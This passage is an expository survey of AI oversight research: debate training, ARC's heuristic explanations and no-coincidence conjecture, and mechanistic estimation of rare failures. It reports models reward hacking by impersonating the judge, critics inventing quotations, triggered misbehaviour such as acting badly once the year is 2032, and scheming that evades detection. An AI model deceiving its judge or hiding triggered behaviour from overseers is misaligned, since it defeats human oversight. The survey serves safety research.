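These experiments used debate to judge answers from models that were already trained. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model earned reward when the judge accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, which earned reward when the judge rejected the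 solution.

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, because the model learned to deceive the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, and the peak was slightly higher, at 74.7% versus 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the solver reply to the critique recovered most of the lost accuracy.

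The critic could deceive the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the judge was weak, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training teaches players to deceive the judge by default, unless the rules restrict them. They also report that in a similar experiment in 2026, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

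## Explanations that fall short of proof

An overseer that can read an agent's code may be able to explain why the agent behaves as it does without being able to prove that it always will. Similarly, mathematicians can often explain why a claim should be true long before anyone has a proof. ARC wants to make such explanations precise enough for a program to check, and then apply them to neural networks.

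The basic step is a rule that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, take over from the mathematician Terence Tao. Someone who can estimate the probabilities of A and B, but knows nothing about how they are related, should start from

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

and revise this on finding a connection.

Their main example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs x and x + 2 that are both prime. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, so treating the two events as independent gives a probability of about 1/ln²x that both numbers are prime. Adding this up for every x to a million predicts about 6,250 pairs. But the two events are related. If x is a prime above 2, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter, because the probability that neither number is divisible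 by 3 is 1/3, rather than the 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 expected under independence. Similar corrections for all larger primes bring the estimate to about 8,250 pairs, which is about 32% above the original estimate and close to the true number of 8,169.

The same first step predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The probability in a heuristic argument therefore accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that someone will notice a connection the argument left out.

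Fermat's Last Theorem shows how large such a revision can be. If "x is a sum of two cubes" and "x is a cube" are treated as independent events, then a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has solutions, though very sparse ones. A search up to a million finds none, which has a probability of about 5% under the independence assumption. But a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that all large solutions would have to arise from smaller ones in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0. For fourth powers, the estimate starts at 2.8%, and the first four corrections move it to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%.

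### A checker for heuristic arguments

A proof checker gives no indication of whether a claim is true until it receives a valid proof. Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that always gives a best guess. It would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and output an estimate that reflects those arguments.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Without any arguments, each digit is estimated at 4.5, the average of 0 through 9, so the estimated sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

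Valid arguments can also mislead. Nine of the 20 digits are 5 or more, and they sum to 60. An agent that proved the values of only those nine would move the estimate to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, which is further from the truth than the overseer's initial 90. An overseer that gets its arguments from an agent therefore needs someone else, such as a critic in a debate, to look for any the agent left out. A formal proof does not have this weakness, because no further argument can overturn it.

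Nobody has yet built a satisfactory estimator. In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed six properties it should have. For example, the estimates for two quantities should add up to the estimate for their sum, and the estimate for a quantity should not be below 0 once the estimator has been given a proof that the quantity is at least 0. They knew of no estimator with all six. The 2024 paper adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Before it is given the proof about √101, its best guess of its later estimate should be 90. The paper shows that, for one class of problems, meeting an exact version of this requirement with an estimator of a simple linear form is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

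For an agent, the quantity could be how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs, where 1 means a failure. The crudest method works through the circuit gate by gate and treats the inputs to each gate as independent. In a three-input example from the 2022 paper, this gives 47% instead of the true 25% because two of the gates share an input. Tracking correlations improves the estimates, but the paper's most general method can produce "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

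Running this circuit on all eight inputs would immediately give the right answer, but it would not show why the answer is 25%. An overseer who wants to know what the circuit will do in new conditions needs both.

### Whether there is always a reason

None of this helps if some behaviour has no explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a no-coincidence principle, which holds that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, the principle implies that someone could find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. Ordinary induction would only predict that the excess of 3s will continue.

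The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a 2025 post by Eric Neyman, turns the principle into a formal conjecture about reversible circuits. In these circuits every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that maps strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits. It has the property P(C) if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verification algorithm V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

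- For every C with the property P(C), there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

The advice string serves as the explanation. Neyman suggests building the random circuits from n² layers of n gates each. Every gate is drawn from the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits, and the wires are assigned to gates at random.

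To see why P(C) would be an outrageous coincidence, replace C with a random permutation, which shuffles all the 3n-bit strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. Each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros, almost independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is therefore

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, about a million inputs that end in 20 zeros should have outputs that also end in 20 zeros, and the chance that none does is about one in 10^455,000. There are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of the suggested size, so none of them should have the property by luck. This assumes that random reversible circuits behave like random permutations, which is itself a conjecture.

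Some circuits do have the property. For example, the circuit that flips every bit has it because n zeros at the end of the input become n ones. This circuit's structure explains why it has the property. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some structure that can be described in a short advice string.

### Earlier versions

ARC first considered circuits with a single output bit, where the coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. This version failed for two reasons. Under some natural ways of drawing random circuits, most deep circuits give the same output for every input, so the coincidence is not surprising. And under a distribution that avoids this problem, V could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1. V would not need any advice, so the conjecture would be true for a reason unrelated to explanations.

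The second version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that no input produces an all-zero output. Sampling no longer works, because finding an all-zero output may take about 2ⁿ attempts. But random circuits still did not behave like random functions. Reversible circuits solve this problem, because a circuit that never gives two inputs the same output cannot be constant.

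Before turning to circuits, ARC studied networks of points with far more triangles than chance would produce. The researchers could prove a no-coincidence principle in that setting but concluded that it was too simple to be interesting.

### What the 99% clause allows

If V never accepted a circuit that lacked the property, an accepted advice string would be a short certificate that P(C) is true. Deciding whether P(C) is true is as hard as any coNP question, so every coNP question would have short certificates, and NP would equal coNP. The conjecture's proposers do not believe the two are equal.

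The proof that P(C) is hard to decide also shows how it relates to safety. Given any ordinary circuit D that outputs 1 when something harmful happens, one can build a reversible circuit C that splits its input into three n-bit strings x, y and z. C leaves x and y unchanged, and flips every bit of z unless D(x) = 1. If z is all zeros, C's output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. P(C) therefore holds exactly when D never outputs 1, which is a typical safety claim.

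However, the conjecture allows V to make mistakes on circuits like this one. Almost no random circuit leaves two thirds of its input untouched, so a V that accepted every circuit built this way, whatever D did, could still satisfy the conjecture. An overseer could not learn from such a V whether D was safe.

Some mistakes of this kind are inevitable. If a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest, it has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has the property, even if nothing else distinguishes it from the 63% that do not. So when V accepts, the overseer learns that the circuit has a feature that could produce the property. ARC hopes for a V that relies on a real structural explanation, but the formal conjecture does not require V to do so.

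### Reasons for belief and doubt

The case for the conjecture rests mainly on Gowers's intuition and the size of the coincidence, with some experimental support. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the conjecture's proposers report that small circuits drawn at random from all those with the property had obvious structure that explained it. They acknowledge that this may not hold for larger circuits.

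According to the same discussion, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Aaronson is one of them. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he suspects that a circuit with the unlikely property may by default have it "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Deliberate obfuscation would not refute the conjecture, though. If someone scrambled a simple circuit with the property, the advice string could contain the simple circuit and the random choices used in the scrambling. V could then repeat the scrambling and compare the results. The conjecture requires only that a short explanation exists, and finding it could be as hard as breaking a cipher. A counterexample would have to be inscrutable even to someone with unlimited time to look for an explanation.

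A commenter objected that most truths about arbitrary programs have no explanation shorter than running them. For example, there need not be a reason that a particular program stops after exactly 100 steps. The reply was to count the opportunities for coincidence. Ten bits can specify 1,024 cases, and if each has a 1% chance of showing some pattern, about ten will show it by coincidence. But the property P(C) is so improbable that no circuit of polynomial size should have it by chance.

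ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by sheer luck. ARC still considers it realistic to find a particular V that probably works. Disproving the conjecture would also be hard, because a disproof would settle a major open problem. If NP equalled coNP, a suitable V would exist, so a disproof would show that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP remains unproved, so nobody has disproved the conjecture, and there appears to be no published proof of it either.

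ARC wants to explain why a trained network performs so much better than a random one, and its belief that such explanations exist comes from the no-coincidence principle. Neyman writes that a disproof of the conjecture could make ARC lose faith in this belief and change its research direction, unless the conjecture failed for a reason unrelated to explanations.

### Reducing the errors

The 1% error rate allowed for V on random circuits is arbitrary. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a March 2025 post, argues that under an extra assumption this rate can be made as small as one likes, not counting the circuits that really have the property.

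A circuit is a false alarm if it lacks the property but some advice string makes V accept it. That advice string and an input that violates the property form a short certificate that the circuit is a false alarm. Because deciding whether a circuit lacks the property is NP-complete, an efficient translation can turn false alarms into circuits that lack the property and all other circuits into circuits that have it. A stricter verifier can therefore require advice for both the original circuit and its translation. Circuits with the property still pass, because their translations have the property too. A false alarm passes only if V also wrongly accepts its translation.

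The extra assumption is that, for some translation, V rejects at least a fixed fraction of the translated false alarms. If that fraction is one half, seven rounds reduce the error rate from 1% to below 0.01%. But if each translation squares the size of the circuit, seven rounds also raise the bound on V's running time to the 128th power.

The assumption is also open to doubt. A translation may leave a recognisable structure in every circuit it produces, as the construction with D does, and V might accept all circuits with that structure. The post suggests that chaining several translations would remove the structure. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that he did not see why the assumption should hold. He still found the stronger conjecture plausible because it allows V much more time, so he thought the argument gave little reason to doubt it. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture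 false.

### Random neural networks as a baseline

A result about neural networks would be closer to what an overseer needs, but we can't call a network's behaviour a coincidence without knowing how a random network behaves. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, work out when a random network behaves like a random function. They draw the network's weights from a bell curve and follow two inputs through its layers. If the correlation between the two signals shrinks towards 0, the outputs end up nearly independent, but if it grows towards 1, the network responds to almost every input in the same way.

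The result depends on the activation function σ, which each neuron applies to its total input. With the weights scaled to keep the signals at a constant size, two signals that start out uncorrelated have, after one layer, a correlation of

(average of σ(z))² / (average of σ(z)²),

where z comes from a standard bell curve. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. For ReLU the correlation is 1/π, or about 0.32. It rises to about 0.49 after another layer and then approaches 1. The function tanh has an average of 0, so uncorrelated signals stay uncorrelated. Dunbar and Aaronson show that correlations die out in this way exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of 0. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from ReLU gives it this property.

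This allows a version of the conjecture for networks. Aaronson's formulation uses a network with 2n input bits and n outputs. The surprising property is that every input produces at least one positive output, where an all-negative output represents a disaster. A random function again has this property with probability of about e^(−2ⁿ). The formal statement in the paper has only n input bits. With n bits, one input on average would produce an all-negative output, so about 37% of random networks would have the property by chance, which is too many for the conjecture's 99% clause.

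Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the network version is true. Their theorem relies on an approximation for very wide networks, and the width generally has to grow exponentially with the number of layers. The remaining dependence between outputs also shrinks much more slowly with size than other researchers have proved for reversible circuits. Random weights describe a network before training, so the theorem provides only a baseline for comparison with a trained agent.

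They suggest that if the original conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and AI models may contain them. But the conjecture would be false if every candidate V failed on some circuits, and those circuits might be rare and unlike anything that training produces.

### Explanations for programs, not people

The conjecture does not require a person to understand the advice string, which only V needs to read. Mathematicians already accept theorems based on millions of lines of Lean that nobody has read, and a heuristic argument about a network with trillions of parameters could be as long and as opaque. ARC does not seek readable explanations because it thinks it is unsafe to assume that people will be able to understand the internal structures that matter for safety.

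The overseer would instead use an explanation as input to another program. One program could estimate how often the agent will fail. Another could check whether the explanation of the agent's behaviour in training also accounts for its latest action, and raise an alarm if it does not. ARC calls this second use mechanistic anomaly detection. Both uses require someone to specify the task formally. A commenter on Neyman's post argued that this is the hard part, because it means recognising a catastrophic output and convincing others that it is one, which a model of the network's internal activity would not do. The content of an explanation can also be disappointing. ARC expects that a language model predicts text well partly because of a long list of simple regularities, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack".

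In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano describes the existence of explanations and the ability to find them as two separate bets. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. ARC needs this second bet to hold if it is to find explanations by an automated search similar to training. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%.

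Anthropic has moved away from seeking complete explanations of models. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team would concentrate on safety work that would be useful within 18 months, because fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them.

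This decision is only indirect evidence about Christiano's second bet, because Anthropic's researchers were looking for explanations that people can use. It provides little evidence about whether explanations exist. ARC's explanations would come with a program that checks them, but nobody can yet produce such explanations for a large network. Anthropic's translations are available now and a person can read them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Without a verifier for the translations, the overseer can measure their reliability only on cases where it already knows what the network was doing.

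## Estimating rare failures from a network's structure

ARC hopes to estimate failure rates that are too low for testing to measure by working out how an agent's network produces its outputs. The scheme in ARC's *Competing with sampling* involves a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a catastrophe detector C, which outputs 1 if it classifies M's output as catastrophic and 0 if not. The overseer trains M to lower

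E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D,

which is how often the detector reports a catastrophe. At the same time, the overseer adjusts D to raise this average, so that training concentrates on the situations in which M is most likely to fail.

The detector could be a group of AI systems that investigate each output at length. This may take much more computation than running M, so the overseer cannot check every output during deployment and has to make failures rare beforehand. But random inputs seldom produce a rare failure, so a sample of them may contain no failures to correct through training.

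Rare failures can also become common when conditions change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. An overseer could test it with forged newspaper articles from 2032, but the model might spot an inconsistency, such as an unlikely president. If the overseer randomises the names and other details, a tiny fraction of the forgeries may be convincing. If the overseer could estimate from the network's structure how often the randomised forgeries would trigger the bad behaviour, it would not have to find a convincing one.

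Some triggers are inputs that the overseer cannot produce. For example, M might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. ARC therefore wants D to be able to cover inputs that the overseer can describe but cannot generate.

### Three independent conditions

Suppose the overseer learns from the structure of C that it reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and from the structure of M and D that the three are independent. If each holds once in a million runs, the probability of a catastrophe is

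10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

An overseer would need to sample about 10¹⁸ runs to see one such failure. An overseer who knows the network's structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million runs in total. These estimates would be rough, and estimating each probability to within about 10% would take 100 million runs per condition.

The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. Suppose that once in a billion runs a single cause, such as a cue about the year, makes all three hold. The failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, yet three million runs have only a 0.3% chance of including such a case. The overseer therefore has to examine how the network works to establish that the conditions are independent, because the samples are very unlikely to reveal a shared cause.

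The estimate also covers only the catastrophes that C recognises:

Pr[harm] ≤ Pr[C reports harm] + Pr[harm that C misses].

A model more capable than the detector could find harmful outputs that fool it. If one output in a million were harmful and fooled the detector, lowering the first term to 10⁻¹⁸ would make almost no difference. ARC proposes adding a mechanistic anomaly detector, A, which outputs 1 whenever C approves an output for an unusual reason, and training M to lower the average of the larger of C(M(x)) and A(x). In a June 2026 research update, a member of ARC wrote that nobody had yet turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that work on it was mostly on hold.

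### The matching sampling principle

Here too, the explanation is meant for a program, not a person. The program uses the explanation to estimate a network's average output, and ARC judges the program by comparing it with sampling.

Write F_θ(x) for C(M(x)), where θ stands for the network's parameters. Averaging F_θ over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of F_θ. For ε = 0.01, this means 10,000 runs and a squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance. In its first form, the matching sampling principle says that every network architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π at most proportional to θ in length, such that for every ε:

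- G takes time at most proportional to 1/ε² runs of F_θ.
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[F_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[F_θ(x)].
- G is mechanistic.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the working rule is that G must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose inputs have 20 bits, a crude analysis predicts an average output of 0, and G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must keep the prediction of 0 for the other inputs and answer 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, unless π gives a reason for them to behave the same way. With a poor explanation, G can therefore report a very low failure rate despite strong evidence of danger, so an overseer would still need ordinary tests to catch common failures.

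The case for the principle rests on the no-coincidence principle, which holds that any gap between a crude prediction and the truth has a cause. Suppose a crude analysis predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 50% of inputs, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling would reveal the gap after about 10,000 runs. If the gap arises because several gates share inputs, π can include this fact and G can correct for it. The output might instead depend on only ten of the bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. π then lists the ten bits, and G runs the circuit on every combination. If G has time for only 512 of them, it uses the crude prediction of 50% for the rest, and its error is only slightly smaller than that of sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC does not claim that G can always do much better than sampling.

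The first form has a flaw, because π could simply contain the value of E[F_θ(x)] for G to copy. ARC repairs this by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. The same π must now help G estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[F_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[F_θ(c, x)]].

If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages to estimate, far too many for π to list. The inequality cannot hold separately for every c, since c might encode a complicated program that π does not describe. An overseer worried about one unusual context therefore gets no guarantee about it.

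Even an estimator that matched sampling would not be accurate enough for rare failures. If F_θ is 1 with a small probability p, its variance is about p. For p = 10⁻¹⁸ and a budget of three million runs, the inequality allows an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹³, which is more than half a million times p. An estimator that always returned 0 would satisfy it. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, because they contain so much structure. The scheme depends on this further conjecture.

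### Explaining a network while it trains

An overseer can use an explanation only if it can find one, so the "train and explain" version of the principle adds an explaining algorithm that runs alongside training. Training turns a random seed s into parameters θ, and the explaining algorithm turns the same seed into an explanation π, in time at most proportional to the training time. The inequality must hold on average over seeds as well as contexts. If explaining took as long as training, producing a model would require twice as much computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

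Watching training may be necessary as well as convenient, because cryptographic obfuscation of the kind that defeats efficient backdoor defences could make a finished network infeasible to analyse. An observer present during training could record the network's structure as training creates it.

G does not check that the explanation π is accurate. This is acceptable if the overseer runs the algorithm that produces π, but not if an untrusted agent supplies π. ARC considered a version in which G can verify π, but G's running time would then increase by a factor equal to the size of θ, which is about a trillion for a model with a trillion parameters.

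### Cumulant propagation on a small network

ARC's main method, cumulant propagation, describes the values in each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve, for which they are all 0. The method starts from the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input.

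Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Its activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

1. The inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.
2. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Both sums have mean 0 and variance 2, and their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0.
3. ReLU turns the sums into h₁ and h₂. For a bell curve with variance 2, the mean after ReLU is 1/√π ≈ 0.564 and the variance is 1 − 1/π ≈ 0.682.
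4. The second layer computes h₁ − h₂, which has mean 0 and variance 2 × 0.682 ≈ 1.36.
5. The method treats h₁ − h₂ as a bell curve with that variance. The mean after a final ReLU is then √1.36 × 0.399 ≈ 0.466.

The true mean is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. The first four steps are exact, so all the error comes from the fifth. Both h₁ and h₂ are 0 in a quarter of cases, which makes their difference exactly 0, whereas a value drawn from a bell curve is almost never exactly 0. Correcting for the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.442. Sampling would need about 120 runs for its typical error to be as small as the uncorrected estimate's error.

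In most networks, the sums in a layer are correlated. If the two sums in step 2 had a small covariance s, the method would give h₁ and h₂ a covariance of s/4, because each ReLU has an average slope of 1/2.

A layer with two neurons is a hard case for this method. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up many nearly independent values. By the central limit theorem, the sum is close to a bell curve, so its first few cumulants describe it well.

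### Wide networks with random weights

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, turn this into a theorem. Their networks have a fixed number of layers, n neurons in each layer and independent random weights. Given the weights of one such network, the algorithm estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs. Running the network once takes about n² operations, so sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an expected squared error of about ε². The paper's best algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε² to be at most about 1/n² but not to shrink faster than every power of 1/n.

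The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K, which gives a squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ for a network of width n. It must treat each neuron's variance separately from its covariances with other neurons, because those covariances shrink as the network gets wider and the variance does not. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate treatment and a related refinement, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

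In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of layers, whereas the error of sampling does not depend on depth. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When compared by running time, the algorithms often did worse than sampling, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to code that nobody had seriously optimised.

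To test the algorithm on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the network's last activation function with a check of whether the value exceeded 3. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. An overseer who saw no failures in that many runs could conclude only that the failure rate was probably below about 1 in 1,900. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities fell to nearly 1 in 57 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing 0.

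The bound from clean tests holds for any network, provided the test inputs are representative. The algorithm's accuracy, however, is an average over networks with random weights, so it gives no assurance about a trained network.

Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, repeatedly adjusting its weights to lower the estimated difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. One possible reason is that the sampling errors in ordinary training vary from step to step and partly cancel, while a mechanistic estimate can repeat the same error every time.

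Training a model on estimates of its failure rate could teach it to avoid a disaster that never occurred in any sample. But training might instead produce weights for which the estimate is too low, leaving the real failure rate unchanged. The estimator must therefore stay accurate as training optimizes the weights to lower its estimate, which is a much stronger requirement than accuracy on random networks.

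ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers cases closer to the example with three conditions. It estimates the average of a product of k randomly chosen factors. If each factor is 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, this average is the chance that all k conditions hold at once, whether or not they are independent. One example is the chance that a random input activates every neuron in a layer. The method multiplies in one factor at a time, then simplifies the result by keeping the parts most likely to affect the final average. It matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on all but one of the problems ARC tried. The exception is the permanent of a random table of 0s and 1s, which counts the ways to pick a 1 from every row without using any column twice.

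### Trained networks

Before this work on random networks, Hilton and Gabriel Wu had tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small trained language models with one to four layers. A "catastrophe" meant that the model's top prediction for the next word was a particular word, such as "tree". Hilton reports that these events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and that each estimation method could use about 100,000 runs of the model. The best method based on the model's internals split the final internal state from each run into two parts, then paired every first part with every second part. This turned 100,000 runs into ten billion artificial cases, and a sorting trick avoided checking them one by one.

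That method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to produce the rare event and then corrects for the skew. The method used only the last layer, so it was a weak test of what a full structural analysis could achieve. But the experiment shows that a method can beat plain sampling without being the best available. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic estimator with access to the training history can match any estimation method. They call this bold, since it would imply that one could work out how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

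ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how hard even tiny trained networks are to analyze. It is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For lists of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, a model with ten parameters is wrong on about one list in 13,000. ARC found that the model's choice depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ depend on which region the inputs fall in. In the regions that produce the errors, these coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the model is wrong only in thin wedges next to the line x₀ = x₁. A few calculations, rather than tens of thousands of runs, show that these wedges contain about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or one in 13,000.

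For lists of three numbers, ARC roughly matched sampling on a model with 32 parameters. For lists of ten, it studied a model with 432 parameters that is right 95.3% of the time. It worked out what five of the model's 16 neurons do and used the same idea to build by hand a larger network that is right 99% of the time. ARC could not use this knowledge to estimate the trained model's accuracy about as well as sampling does, and it would consider doing so a major breakthrough. The largest language models have billions of times as many parameters as this model.

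ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation after every step of training. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because it can leave out most higher-order cumulants, but training can make particular ones large, and updating the explanation would require identifying them. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the last set of weights is trained.

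In its June 2026 update, ARC says that its researchers did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". In 2026, ARC and the company AIcrowd launched a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to find better methods for random networks only. AIcrowd describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple mathematics problems but cannot predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

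### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on this theory at ARC until January 2025 and left sceptical. One of his objections in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. An explanation of a language model's accuracy has to take patterns in its training text as given, such as "Obama" following "Barack". But if observed patterns can be taken as given, one of them might be that the model always behaves well when asked, and deception could then go unnoticed. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which patterns an explanation can take as given.

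In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had recently returned to ARC said that ARC had once expected to accept some facts about computations without explanation, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now aims to explain everything that happens inside a computation and to take only facts about outside data as given. Among those, it would choose the simplest set from which the model's performance follows. This criterion favors simple patterns, such as "Obama" following "Barack", over an assumption like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

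The June update gives another reason to learn about outside data from samples. Training has shaped the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has shaped the natural world this way. This reason is weaker when the inputs come from attackers or other AI systems.

Matolcsi also doubted that an explanation of limited size could include the right details. Scheming may not affect how well a model performs in training, so a search for what explains good performance could miss it. The search would have to include scheming while omitting countless other details that don't affect performance either. According to the reply, ARC no longer plans to select details this way. It wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that covers all the structure training has created, and the estimator would compute any unstructured details when a question required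 them. This answers the objection, but the explanation has to cover much more, and the reply acknowledges that this makes the agenda look "a lot more ambitious".

ARC agrees with Matolcsi that if the model builds another AI system to do its work, an explanation of the model does not show that the new system is safe. A different ARC researcher conceded that no realistic application can avoid facts about outside data, and worried that very small estimates could be "lost in the noise". In the example with three conditions, an unexplained error of one in a billion anywhere in the calculation would be far larger than an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸.

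Christiano regards the current research as a specific bet that evidence can prove wrong. He thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
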